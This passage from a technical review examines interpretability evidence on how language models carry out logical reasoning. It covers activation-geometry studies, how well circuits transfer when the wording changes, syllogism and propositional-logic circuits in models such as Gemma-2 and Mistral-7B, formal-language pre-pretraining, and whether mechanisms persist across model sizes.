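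The fixed order also makes the eligibility task a weak test of the most distinctive part of the finding, the fall between the two peaks. In a height-5 Boolean tree, the model solves between 7 and 15 other nodes before it reuses a value from the bottom row. In the eligibility task the waits are much shorter:

| Item | Reused for | Items in between |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | G1 | 1 |
| C2 | G1 | 0 |
| G1 | Final | 3 |
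| C3 | G2 | 1 |
| C4 | G2 | 0 |
| G2 | Final | 0 |

Half of the values are needed again on the next line, which leaves little time for compression and recovery. Only G1 goes unused for more than one item. A longer set of rules, in which a criterion near the beginning mattered again near the end, would test the fall properly even with the same prose.

The labels in the free-text version also matter, because the model uses them to find the next step and the researchers use them to decide where to measure. Someone reasoning in ordinary prose may take the criteria in any order, skip those that can't affect the outcome, or go back to correct a mistake. With an OR rule, for instance, Hawkins's credit score and savings are irrelevant once his age and income have qualified him. Researchers could not align such answers by line number. If they used the pulse to decide when each step happened, the resulting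 alignment would not be evidence for the pulse.

Even on the Boolean trees, the evidence is largely correlational. Masking the text is a useful intervention that changes what the model writes, but it doesn't change the geometry directly. To test whether the model uses the pulse to compute a parent node's value, researchers would need to suppress the pulse at that node, leave the rest of the vector intact, and see whether the value comes out wrong. If the value were still correct, the pulse would be a by-product of the calculation, and whether it transfers to prose would matter less.

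The revision seems to rule out some narrow explanations of the original result. The pulse doesn't depend on one model, one output template or inputs made only of truth values. It has not yet been shown in reasoning where the rules are in prose, or where the model chooses its own steps.

### Evidence from other studies

No other group appears to have published a replication of the pulse so far, nor has a detailed criticism of it appeared. Some related studies have used other measures to examine the geometry of less constrained chains of thought. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) labelled stretches of text by the reasoning operation they performed and tested whether activations from new text revealed the operation. They did in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B, most clearly in the middle layers, which agrees with the location of the first rise on Boolean trees. But the labels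 describe the kind of step the model is taking, while the pulse concerns the value that the step produces. In the middle and late layers, information about the operation was also spread across the tokens of a step, which seems unlike a brief peak at one token.

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues found that successive steps in solving mathematical problems occupy different regions of the activation space, which become easier to separate in deeper layers. Models without reasoning training already had this structure. This fits with the pulse in Qwen2.5-14B, though again the structure reflects a step's position in the solution rather than a truth value.

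The revision adds little evidence about whether the findings hold in larger models. The two models tested on the prose version have 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the two larger ones, with 14 and 20 billion, were tested only on the Boolean task. No model with 70 billion or more has been tested on either.

Other geometric measures suggest that results from models with 8 billion parameters may not carry over to larger models in every subject. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 chains of thought from models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In legal reasoning, the activations occupied 45% fewer dimensions in the larger model (274, down from 501). In science and mathematics, the geometry hardly changed. This is one author's analysis and it didn't measure the pulse, so it doesn't show what a 70B model would do on either task. But eligibility rules are more like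 legal reasoning than mathematics, which is a reason not to assume that the prose result would look the same at 70B.

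## Does a model use the same mechanism when the wording changes?

Here are two short arguments:

- If moisture gathers over the city, thunderclouds form. Moisture is gathering over the city. So thunderclouds form.
- If the firm's profits cover its interest payments, the bank will lend. The profits cover the payments. So the bank will lend.

When a model accepts two arguments of the form "A implies B, and A, so B", one about weather and one about finance, it may use the same mechanism for both or a different one for each. Researchers can't tell which from its answers, so they keep the logic fixed, change the wording and examine the model's internals. The simplest method is to compare its activations on the two versions. A more demanding method is to find a circuit on one version and measure its faithfulness on the other. Chun and colleagues' eligibility task couldn't isolate the effect of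 wording because it also changed the logical problem.

### The path of a deduction

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, compared activations. They had GPT-5 write 30 abstract deductions of 8 to 16 steps, then rewrite each one on 20 topics and in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. A smaller model read each text. For every step t, the researchers averaged the final-layer vectors of the step's tokens to get one point, yₜ. Tokens can attend to earlier steps, so yₜ also reflects what came before. A whole deduction becomes a path of points, which they described in three ways:

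- **Position** is the point itself, yₜ.
- **Velocity** is the move from the previous point, yₜ − yₜ₋₁.
- **Curvature** is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three consecutive points.

If θ is the angle between two successive moves, then

curvature = 2 sin θ / ‖yₜ₊₁ − yₜ₋₁‖

A straight path has zero curvature, and a sharp turn over a short distance has high curvature. The researchers compared positions and velocities by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For curvature, they calculated the correlation between the series of values from each text. The table shows the averages for texts that share their logic, topic or language.

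| Measure | What the texts share | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 0.6B, steps shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Logic | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Position | Topic | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Position | Language | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Velocity | Logic | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Velocity | Topic | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Velocity | Language | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Curvature | Logic | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
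| Curvature | Topic | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Curvature | Language | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Position depends mainly on language. Topic has a weaker effect, which is clearer in plots of individual texts than in these averages. Velocity and curvature instead depend mainly on the logic. Four other Qwen models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters gave almost the same pattern.

Some of this follows from subtraction. If each point is the sum of a part for the language, a part for the topic and a part for the step, subtracting one point from the next removes the language and the topic, so velocity reflects only what changes between steps. That could be either the logic or the form of the sentences, since the different versions share both. In one nine-step example, steps 1 and 2 are "if" sentences, and step 3 is a general statement about any x. The last four steps cite earlier ones by number, as in "from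 [1] and [5]", and the numbers are the same for every topic and language. A model that represented only sentence types and step numbers might therefore produce similar velocities across versions.

The shuffled baseline doesn't settle this because, if each text gets its own shuffle, the comparison pairs step 4 of one deduction with an unrelated step of another, and the similarity should disappear whatever velocity measures. A more informative control would apply the same shuffle to every version of a deduction. The sentence forms would still line up, but some conclusions would come before their premises, so a fall in similarity would suggest that the similarity depended on the logic.

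Zhou and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their challenge to the "stochastic parrot" view that language models lack genuine understanding of language. A velocity similarity of 0.17 means that most of each move differs between versions. The models only read finished deductions, and the researchers didn't alter any activations. They also say they can't relate their measures to the accuracy of a model's answers, because they didn't study generation. The results show that the shape of the path correlates with the structure of the text, but not whether the model uses that shape to reason.

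### Exchanging circuits between versions

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, carried out the more demanding test, though on four tasks that don't include Boolean logic:

- **Indirect object identification:** completing a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to".
- **Entity binding:** reading which object is in which box, then naming the object in one of them.
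- **Addition:** completing sums such as "10 + 50 =".
- **Sequence completion:** continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt.

Researchers wrote 32 variants of these tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter but not the rule that determines the right answer. For each variant, they searched for a circuit using 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of the model's connections, and measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from that variant and from related ones. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse than the new variant's own circuit by more than the sampling noise. They compared 136 pairs of variants in total across GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

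| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Among the other 35 pairs, 15 transfer in both directions, 16 in one and 4 in neither.

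One-way transfer often occurs because one version of the task requires everything the other does and something more. In Llama, a circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the reverse failed.

A circuit can fail after a change that a reader would barely notice. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object that were otherwise worded the same. Many Boolean problems also list several facts and then ask a question that depends on one of them. A circuit found with the relevant fact listed first might therefore fail when that fact comes eighth, even if the problem isn't rewritten as prose.

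Comparing the connections in two circuits is a poor way to predict whether one can replace the other. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one, and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Even the circuits that failed to transfer had most of their connections in common, whereas two random selections of 5% of the connections would have an overlap of about 0.03.

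The count of failures may be somewhat too high. The researchers estimated noise by resampling the test prompts, but not the prompts they used to find circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found in other tasks that resampling the prompts used to find a circuit can produce a substantially different one, even when the wording stays the same.

Rai and colleagues show why it would be misleading to pool both versions and search for a single circuit that handles both, instead of exchanging circuits. They mixed equal numbers of addition and entity-binding prompts and searched for one circuit in Llama.

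| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task, but it was largely two mechanisms joined together. Of its connections, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% were in both, and 2% were in neither. Similarly, if a researcher pooled symbolic and prose versions of a logic problem, a high faithfulness score on both would not show whether the model uses the same mechanism for them.

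The proposed remedy is to group the prompts by which connections matter for each one before searching. In all seven pairs with no transfer, this grouping largely separated the two variants without access to their labels. In the other pairs, it was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random.

### Syllogisms in letters and in words

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, tested a symbolic circuit on worded versions of the same logical form. They gave GPT-2 Medium, a pretrained model with 345 million parameters, incomplete syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct continuation is C, and the likely error is B, which followed "All A are" in the first premise. They scored the model by the logit of C minus the logit of B.

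For activation patching, they replaced the second B with a letter that appeared nowhere else, so the premises no longer connected. A second set of patches changed all the letters, to show how the model moves each term to the end of the text. They describe the circuit as follows:

1. Some fairly early heads favour B, because the text is repeating the start of the first premise.
2. At the second B, induction heads detect the repetition. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to what followed it.
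3. At the position of C, a head in layer 11 collects this information and suppresses B.
4. Later heads carry the result to the last token, where C overtakes B.

The researchers then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages. When the problems used letters, disabling the circuit lowered the model's score, and keeping only the circuit restored it completely. The same happened when the problems used numbers instead of letters, or "each ... is" instead of "all ... are".

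With ordinary words, the circuit was still necessary whether or not the premises were true. Keeping only the circuit restored much of the score for arguments with true premises, such as "All men are humans, all humans are mortal", but the circuit was no longer sufficient when a premise was false, as in "All pilots are people, all people are blond".

The researchers' explanation is that heads outside the circuit add associations between particular words, and a further experiment fits this. They replaced the subject of the argument, "pilots", which should make no difference to the choice between "blond" and "people". The score changed by 0.00 on average in arguments written with letters (standard deviation 0.64), but fell by 0.66 on average in arguments written with words (standard deviation 1.27). The effect varies a lot from one argument to another.

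This is good evidence that one mechanism contributes to both versions, but the mechanism may not be logical inference. "All A are B. Some B are C" repeats B in the same way but implies nothing about how A and C are related. A circuit that only suppresses the repeated term would favour C there too. Kim and colleagues themselves contrast the mechanism with the systematic use of abstract rules. GPT-2 Medium was also not very good at the task, preferring the right term in 67% of syllogisms of the valid form.

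They tested the circuit on 15 valid forms of syllogism. It was necessary and sufficient for five, including all four on which the model scored at least 60%. Patching gave broadly similar patterns in larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and in Pythia and Llama models of up to 1 billion. Two Qwen2.5 models suppressed B at the last token instead of at C. Similar activity didn't guarantee right answers. Pythia-1B had a compatible pattern but chose the right term for only 30% of the syllogisms written with letters.

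### Does the model separate validity from plausibility?

An argument's validity depends only on its form, so a mechanism independent of wording should represent validity separately from the conclusion's truth. Bertolazzi and colleagues, whose behavioural results on believable and unbelievable syllogisms appear above, also looked for this separation inside ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

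The researchers averaged the model's vectors just before it answered "valid" and just before it answered "invalid", then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction for validity. They made a direction for plausibility in the same way, from a task in which the model judged single statements true or false. To check that a direction affects the answer, they added it to the vectors when the model was about to give the negative answer and subtracted it when the model was about to give the positive one. In late layers, this reversed nearly every answer.

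In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine similarity between the validity and plausibility directions was 0.48 to 0.64. Two comparison directions, one for whether a request is harmless and one for which of two terms is more general, had similarities to the validity direction of −0.17 to 0.13. The plausibility direction could also reverse judgements of validity in some late layers, and the validity direction could reverse judgements of truth.

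The directions for "valid" and "true" may overlap partly because they share a component for endorsement. Both words endorse what the model has just read, while "harmless" and "more general" don't. But across models and prompts, belief affected the answers more when the two directions were more similar, which suggests that the overlap matters for reasoning.

Reducing the influence of plausibility provides further evidence. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the average activation during the validity task, subtracted the average during the truth task, and added 1.5 times the difference to one layer. This cut the effect of plausibility on accuracy from 35 percentage points to 7.2 in Qwen2.5-32B, and from 21 to 4.3 in Qwen3-14B. Qwen2.5-32B's overall accuracy hardly changed, rising from 81.6% to 82.2%.

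Chain of thought also greatly reduced the effect of belief without significantly reducing the overlap between the directions, so overlap can't be the whole explanation. Writing out the steps may establish the right answer before the final judgement, leaving plausibility less chance to change it. The study measured only the last token before the answer, so it can't show what happens during those steps. It also used only syllogisms written in words, so it doesn't show whether the same validity direction would work on syllogisms written with letters.

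### Formal languages first, text second

Researchers can also train a model on a language without words, which they call pre-pretraining, then train it on ordinary text and check whether it still uses what it learned first. For the first stage, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used strings of brackets such as "( [ ) ]", in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one but pairs of different types may cross.

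Researchers trained a model with 160 million parameters for 500 steps on strings of brackets and then for 10,000 steps on web text. Before the web text stage, they identified the half of its attention heads that best preserved its performance on brackets. After that stage, they compared three versions of the model: one with only this half, one with only the other half, and one with a random half. The version with the bracket heads was the best at predicting text and at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It was still worse than the intact model, so the remaining heads also mattered.

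Bracket training also let a model with 1 billion parameters reach its usual performance with 33% fewer tokens (1.10 billion instead of 1.63 billion). Training on random strings made the smaller model worse, so extra training on just any data was not enough.

The heads learned first therefore stayed important, but a head can stay important while its function changes. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) examined the heads' functions directly in models with 127 million parameters. They first trained the models on natural language, on brackets or on sequences of grammatical labels such as "noun" and "verb". Then they reset everything tied to the first vocabulary and trained the models on English text.

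Models that started with English formed induction heads in the first stage and kept using them in almost the same places. The bracket-trained model formed none in that stage. Across three runs of its text stage, induction heads appeared in 19 different places, none of them shared by all three runs. Only one head that attends to the previous token carried over consistently. This is compatible with the findings of Hu and colleagues, who kept the first vocabulary's vectors and measured how much the heads mattered, not what they did. But it means their result can't establish that a bracket-matching mechanism survived to process English.

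Fittschen and colleagues also copied the induction circuit from the English-trained model, along with the entire layer that feeds it, into an otherwise random model. After training on 30 million words, the recipient had 79% of the benefit of the full first stage, compared with 37% when they copied random heads with the same layer. A version they built by hand, without copying any weights, gave 102%. This is strong causal evidence for a mechanism that doesn't depend on particular words, but the mechanism finds and copies repeated tokens rather than evaluating an argument.

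Retrieval also seems to explain the benefits of bracket training in larger models. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. Bracket training helped at every size, although the average gain at 7 billion was only 0.6 percentage points. They also tried 12 combinations of model size and training text, using models of up to 3 billion parameters. Recall of a list from earlier in the text improved in all 12, and in seven the gain was larger than its variation during training. For judgements of grammar, the gain was larger than its variation in only one.

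They also trained models on the successive states of a neural cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to their neighbours. These states have no grammar of nested brackets, but models with 3 billion parameters gained an average of 1.2 points from them, compared with 1.3 from brackets. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that models trained this way had 22 times as many attention heads that match repeated patterns as randomly initialised models.

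The practical benefit of pre-pretraining is disputed. Fittschen and colleagues summarise a replication, *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which found that the gains were inconsistent across model sizes, vocabularies and languages. According to the same summary, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found no advantage over training on natural language with the same amount of computation.

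*Logic Before Language* (2026) comes closest to the tasks discussed here, because it uses formal logical derivations as the first stage of training. According to its title, this helps models acquire skills and makes them easier to compress. Faster learning alone wouldn't show that a model uses the same inference mechanism for symbols and prose. To show that, researchers would need to identify the attention heads that apply a rule in the formal derivations and test whether those heads apply the same rule in prose.

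### At what level is the mechanism the same?

The evidence that a model reuses some of the same mechanisms when the wording changes is strongest for simple operations, such as finding an earlier token, copying it or suppressing a repeated term. These operations work with many different words and symbols, and researchers have confirmed their role by disabling or transplanting the components involved. They are useful for many tasks besides logic.

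Complete circuits do not appear to be fully independent of wording. The syllogism circuit required additional heads when the premises were false, and most of the circuits that Rai and colleagues exchanged failed in at least one direction. A model might still use different components to carry out the same logical steps in each version, in which case the mechanism would be the same at the level of the algorithm. The similar paths that Zhou and colleagues found are compatible with this, but they are not enough to infer an algorithm because sentence form could also explain the similarity.

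None of these studies took a circuit from a Boolean problem written in symbols and tested it on the same problem written in prose, or the reverse. To test this directly, researchers could find the components that compute one AND node, rewrite the problem in words with the facts in the same order, and check whether those components still determine the node's value. The test should include facts that are obviously false in the real world, because the syllogism circuit was no longer sufficient with such facts.

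## Do small models trained on logic work like large pretrained ones?

The most direct comparison comes from a project at Purdue University and Google. *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) first studies a three-layer transformer trained from scratch, then Mistral-7B and, more briefly, Gemma-2-9B. The later version, *A Implies B* (NeurIPS 2025), concentrates on the pretrained models and adds Gemma-2-27B.

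### The three-layer model

The small model's problems have five rules, three facts and a question:

- Rules: V implies E. K implies D. D or E implies A. T implies S. P implies T.
- Facts: K is true. V is false. P is true.
- Question: A.

Three of the rules form a chain that ends in an operator, which is "or" in this example. The other two form a plain chain from P to S. The model has to write a minimal proof, which mentions only the necessary facts. The proof starts with "K is true", derives D from K and then derives A from D.

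Writing the first word, K, is much harder for the model than writing the truth value at the end. To write K, it has to work out which chain the question concerns, which facts start that chain, and which of those facts settles the answer. Once the proof steps were in the context, a linear probe on layer 2 read the final truth value with 100% accuracy.

Hong and colleagues used a model with three layers, three attention heads per layer and no MLPs, the smallest design they tried that solved every test problem. They trained it on 2 million problems with both "and" and "or", and shuffled the rules and facts so that the model couldn't rely on their order.

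The model's computation depends on which chain the question concerns. For the plain chain, a linear probe at the question token after layer 2 could read the right first word with over 97% accuracy. The layer-3 heads put more than 90% of their attention on that token and pass the word along. For the operator chain, the same heads put less than 5% of their attention on the question token and attend to the rules and facts instead.

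A single direction in the output of layer 2 works as a switch between these two modes. The researchers estimated it by averaging that output over 1,000 plain-chain problems, then ran two tests:

- They subtracted the direction on new plain-chain problems. The model consistently wrote the first word that the operator chain would have needed.
- They added it on operator-chain problems. More than 95% of layer-3 attention moved to the question token, but in over 90% of cases the model didn't write the first word for the plain chain.

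The switch probably failed in the second test because layer 2 hadn't put the plain chain's answer at that token, so there was nothing there to pass along.

For the operator chain, the model seems to match two lists. At the token where the answer begins, a probe on layer 2 always picked a variable that was true if the operator was "or" and false if it was "and". In the example, that narrows the choice to K and P. Two heads in layer 3 attend to the rules, and a probe on their combined output identified K and V as the start of the operator chain. Only K is on both lists. Hong and colleagues suggest this algorithm but say their evidence doesn't fully confirm it.

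They also replaced the layer-2 vector at the answer token with one from a version of the same problem that had the opposite operator, and accuracy fell from 100% to about 71%. Changing the operator changes the correct first word only when the two starting facts differ, which is half the time with random truth values. If layer 3 had taken the operator from this vector alone, accuracy should have fallen to about 50% or lower. Layer 3 probably gets some information about the operator from the rules too.

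### Four families of heads in Gemma-2-9B

The pretrained models received a shorter problem:

- Rules: A or B implies C. D implies E.
- Facts: B is false. A is true. D is true.
- Question: C.

In the problems given to Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the operator was always "or", and exactly one of A and B was true. D was also always true. If D had been false, the model could have written down the only true fact without looking at the rules.

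Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers with 16 attention heads in each. The heads with the most influence on its first word belong to four families:

1. **Rule-locating heads** (four heads, layers 19 to 23). At the question token, C, they attend to the end of "A or B implies C", and so bring information about that rule to the question token.
2. **Rule-moving heads** (three heads, layers 20 to 24). At the colon after "Answer", where the model is about to write, they attend to the question token and the two tokens after it. They carry the information about the rule to the colon.
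3. **Fact-processing heads** (four heads, layers 24 to 26). From the colon, they attend most strongly to the relevant fact, "A is true".
4. **Decision heads** (two heads, layers 28 and 30). They attend to A in both the rule and the fact, and the model writes "A".

Locating the rule may not require any logic. The head starts from the letter C and finds the earlier place where C ends a rule, which is close to the token matching that induction heads do. The families may therefore be general-purpose mechanisms that the model uses on a logic problem.

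### Testing the roles

Attention patterns show where a head looks but not whether its output matters. Hong and colleagues tested that with three kinds of counterfactual prompt.

Replacing C with E in the question changes the correct first word from A to D. The researchers patched each head's query, key and value vectors separately. Only the rule-moving heads responded strongly to patched values, as expected of heads that always attend to the same position and pass on the information there. In the other families, patching the query vectors had a large effect, so the question changes where those heads attend.

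Swapping the positions of the two rules doesn't change the answer, but patching key vectors from the swapped prompt into the original should send the rule-locating heads to the wrong rule. In Gemma-2-9B, this patching weakened the model's preference for the right word. In Mistral-7B, patching the keys used by the strongest rule-locating head raised the average loss, a measure of prediction error, by 81%.

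The fact swap makes A false and B true, so the first word changes from A to B. In Mistral's facts section, only the keys that serve the fact-processing heads had a strong effect, moving the answer about a third of the way to B. In Gemma-2-9B, the fact swap also revealed a head in layer 23 that the question swap had missed. The researchers suspect the question swap missed this head because the head finds the right fact reliably only for the plain rule.

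They then tested the circuit as a whole. They ran the model on the prompt with the swapped question, but froze every attention head outside the circuit at its activation from the original prompt. The MLPs ran normally. For the example, the score is

score = (logit of D − logit of A, with the circuit active) / (logit of D − logit of A, undisturbed)

A score of 1 means the answer switches as fully as in a normal run. A score of −1 means the model still prefers A as strongly as it would normally prefer D.

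| Heads allowed to respond to the new question | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Circuit without rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Circuit without rule-moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Circuit without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Circuit without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

Thirteen of Gemma-2-9B's 672 heads recover 94% of the logit difference. Removing either the rule-locating heads or the decision heads leaves almost none of the effect, as Hong and colleagues write. They say the same of the fact-processing heads, but this is an overstatement, because without those heads Gemma's score still rises from −1 to 0.17, about 60% of the rise that the whole circuit produces.

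This is probably because the score compares D with A, which belong to different rules. A model that has found the right rule can rank D above A without checking any facts. It needs the facts to choose between A and B, but the score doesn't measure that choice.

The whole-circuit test also can't show what happens before the model reaches the question. The two prompts are identical up to that point, so the earlier activations are the same in both runs and freezing them changes nothing. The 13 heads are enough to redirect an answer once other components have processed the rules and facts. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the lower layers may do significant processing of this kind, which they didn't analyse.

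### Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B

The circuit in Mistral-7B has 14 heads, and their attention patterns fit the same four families. However, some heads change roles depending on the token position or the question. One head in layer 14 locates the rule at the question token but processes facts at the colon. Another acts as a rule-moving head only when the question concerns the plain rule.

In 2024, the researchers described the strategies of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B as "surprisingly similar, and human-like". The abstract of *A Implies B* more cautiously describes "analogous but not identical mechanisms" in the three pretrained models. The caution is sensible because there is no accepted way to measure how similar circuits in different models are. Matching attention patterns are not enough to show that two circuits are similar, just as the compatible patterns Kim and colleagues found in their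 syllogism study didn't guarantee right answers.

Gemma-2-27B was given the full problem, in which the operator can be "and" or "or". To find heads that depend on the operator, the researchers replaced "or" with "and" while keeping A true and B false. This changes the correct first word from A to B, because the false fact now determines the result. Two heads in layer 23 attended to both the operator in the relevant rule and the facts, and had the strongest direct effects on the decision heads. Heads in layers 20 and 22 fed into these two and seemed to supply information about the operator.

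The 27B model also does more in parallel. Some of its fact-processing heads strongly affect the output logits directly, as well as through the decision heads. The researchers lacked the computing power to study this model as thoroughly as the smaller ones.

### Is size the reason for the differences?

Hong and colleagues conclude that only some insights from their small model generalise to the pretrained ones. The small model mixes its steps together, while the pretrained models mostly use separate components for different steps. The models differ in much besides size, so size may not explain this difference.

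| | Three-layer model | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Logic problems only | General text | General text | General text |
| Rules in each problem | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Operators | "and", "or" | "or" | "or" | "and", "or" |
| Correct proofs | 100% | about 70% | about 83% | 86% |

The pretrained models also had worked examples in the prompt, whereas the small model was trained on the task. The accuracies aren't directly comparable either. Mistral's 70% is for questions about the "or" rule, and it scored 96% on the plain rule. An appendix describes the 27B model as nearly perfect, probably because that passage is about the easier "or" version.

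Depth explains some of the mixing. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't use each other's results. Locating the rule, moving it, checking the facts and deciding are steps that each depend on the one before, so the sequence needs at least four layers of attention. The small model has three, so it must combine steps or use a different method. But Gemma-2-9B could also combine steps in its many layers and mostly doesn't, so depth can't be the whole explanation. Training on general text may have given Gemma heads for matching and copying that it can use one after another, while the small model was trained on only one kind of problem.

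The extra operator heads in the 27B model are even weaker evidence about size. When the rule is always "or", a model can output whichever of A and B is true without using the operator. Researchers who test Gemma-2-9B only on such problems wouldn't find operator heads even if the model had them. To attribute the difference to scale, they would first have to test both Gemma models on the version with "and".

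Another proposed difference is that the small model prepares partial answers before the question appears, while the pretrained models mostly calculate them afterward. Programmers use the term "lazy evaluation" for putting off a calculation until its result is needed.

The evidence doesn't establish that the small model works ahead. The probes found its partial answer at the answer token, which comes after the question. The partial answer looks like advance work because it doesn't yet depend on the question, so K and P are both candidates even though P belongs to the other chain. In another test, the researchers asked about the operator chain and trained probes to read the first word for the plain chain, using every layer and every token from the question onward. The best probe scored 32.7%, about the same as picking one of the three facts at random. The small model therefore doesn't seem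 to keep both answers ready, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

The evidence that pretrained models don't start reasoning until they reach the question is incomplete for a different reason. The question swap finds only heads whose activity depends on the question, so it can't detect reasoning done before the question appears. Researchers could test whether Gemma-2-9B reasons earlier by probing for the value of C at the last fact, where the model already has all the information needed to infer that C is true.

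One comparison in the project came closer to a pure test of size. Among models trained only on the logic task, deeper ones with more attention heads did better on more complex variants, according to an abstract of *A Implies B* on Google's website. That result is about accuracy, though, and a more accurate model may use a different method from a less accurate one.

### More rules and more pretrained models

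Chen and colleagues criticise the earlier work for relying on a single logical structure. Their study covers 11 laws of Boolean logic, such as De Morgan's laws, in one- or two-step problems that the model must immediately answer True or False. They tested only Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in the paper's first version, from January 2026, and later added Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

To find out in which layers each part of the prompt matters, they replaced that part's activations in one layer with the average over the whole prompt. The facts mattered most in the early layers, the expression in the middle layers and the question in the late ones. This order was the same in all four models and didn't change when the expression came before the facts, so the layout of the prompt can't fully explain it.

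Their patching results suggest that pretrained models sometimes begin computing the answer before the question appears. In the prompt "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", the expression ends before the question "C is" begins. Yet in the middle layers, the vector at the end of the expression had the largest effect on the answer. The models must therefore move information about the facts to that position before they process the question, and they may evaluate the expression there. This prompt has only one expression, so the model can evaluate it without knowing the question. In the prompts of Hong and colleagues, which of two rules is relevant depends on the question. Whether a pretrained model begins before the question may therefore depend on the prompt as much as on the model.

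The two Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison of sizes because they belong to the same family and received the same prompts. The stages came in the same order in both. When the facts came first, the 14B model was more accurate on one-step problems (92.6% against 86.4%) but less accurate on two-step problems (82.7% against 87.6%). However, the models differ in size by less than a factor of two, so the result can't show what happens at much larger scales.

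Chen and colleagues also found three types of attention head in every model. Some mark the boundaries between parts of the prompt, some gather information within a part, and some retrieve the truth values of facts. This is not very surprising, because the method assigns each selected head to the type that fits best. It labelled 370 heads in Qwen3-8B and 314 in Mistral-7B, far more than the 14 in Hong and colleagues' Mistral circuit.

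Disabling the heads is a better test. In Qwen3-14B, disabling the leading heads of all three types cut accuracy from 94.8% to 53.0%, while disabling a random selection of other heads hardly changed how strongly the model favoured the right answer. In Mistral-7B, disabling random heads also did serious damage, so the test gives little evidence that this model has specialised heads.

This doesn't contradict the sparse Mistral circuit that Hong and colleagues found. They gave the base model worked examples, while Chen and colleagues gave none to a version trained to follow instructions. The interventions also differ. Replacing a head's output with an average over many problems removes all information specific to the current problem, whereas patching from a prompt with one changed word keeps most of it.

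Difficulty may also matter. Patching the facts in late layers had more effect on types of problem that were harder for a model, with an average correlation of 0.449. The models seem to keep using the facts in later layers when a problem is hard for them. If a single model's processing changes with difficulty, comparing a small model that makes no mistakes with a pretrained one that fails on 30% of "or" questions can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of size.

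Chen and colleagues leave longer chains, ordinary prose and written-out steps for future work. Nobody appears to have published a circuit analysis of these problems in a model trained to reason at length. Chun and colleagues used such a model in their main experiments, but they measured the geometry of its activations rather than identifying a circuit.

Such a model could write about the rules before choosing a fact, so it would no longer have to do all its planning internally before the first word of its proof. It might still use the same heads. Hong and colleagues patched Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B again after the models had written "A is true", at the point where the next words would be "A or B implies C". Both models reused their rule-locating and decision heads to choose the rule.

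## Do mechanisms in small pretrained models reappear in much larger ones?

The largest pretrained model in the logic circuit studies is only about four times the size of the smallest, and the models also differ in training data, design and the prompts they were given. To isolate the effect of size, researchers need models that differ in little else. Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, comes close because its developers trained every size on the same text. They also released copies from many points in training. Much of the best evidence about size therefore comes from Pythia, but it concerns simple language tasks rather than logic.

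### What might reappear

Two models can give the same answers by different methods, so matching behaviour doesn't establish a shared mechanism. Requiring exactly the same components would be too strict, though. The heads within a layer have no natural order, so head 6 of layer 4 in one model has no special link to head 6 of layer 4 in another, and a 12-layer model has no layer 40 at all. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates five ways in which components of two models can correspond:

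- **Function:** they do the same job, wherever they are.
- **Position:** they sit at the same depth, counted in layers or as a fraction of the whole.
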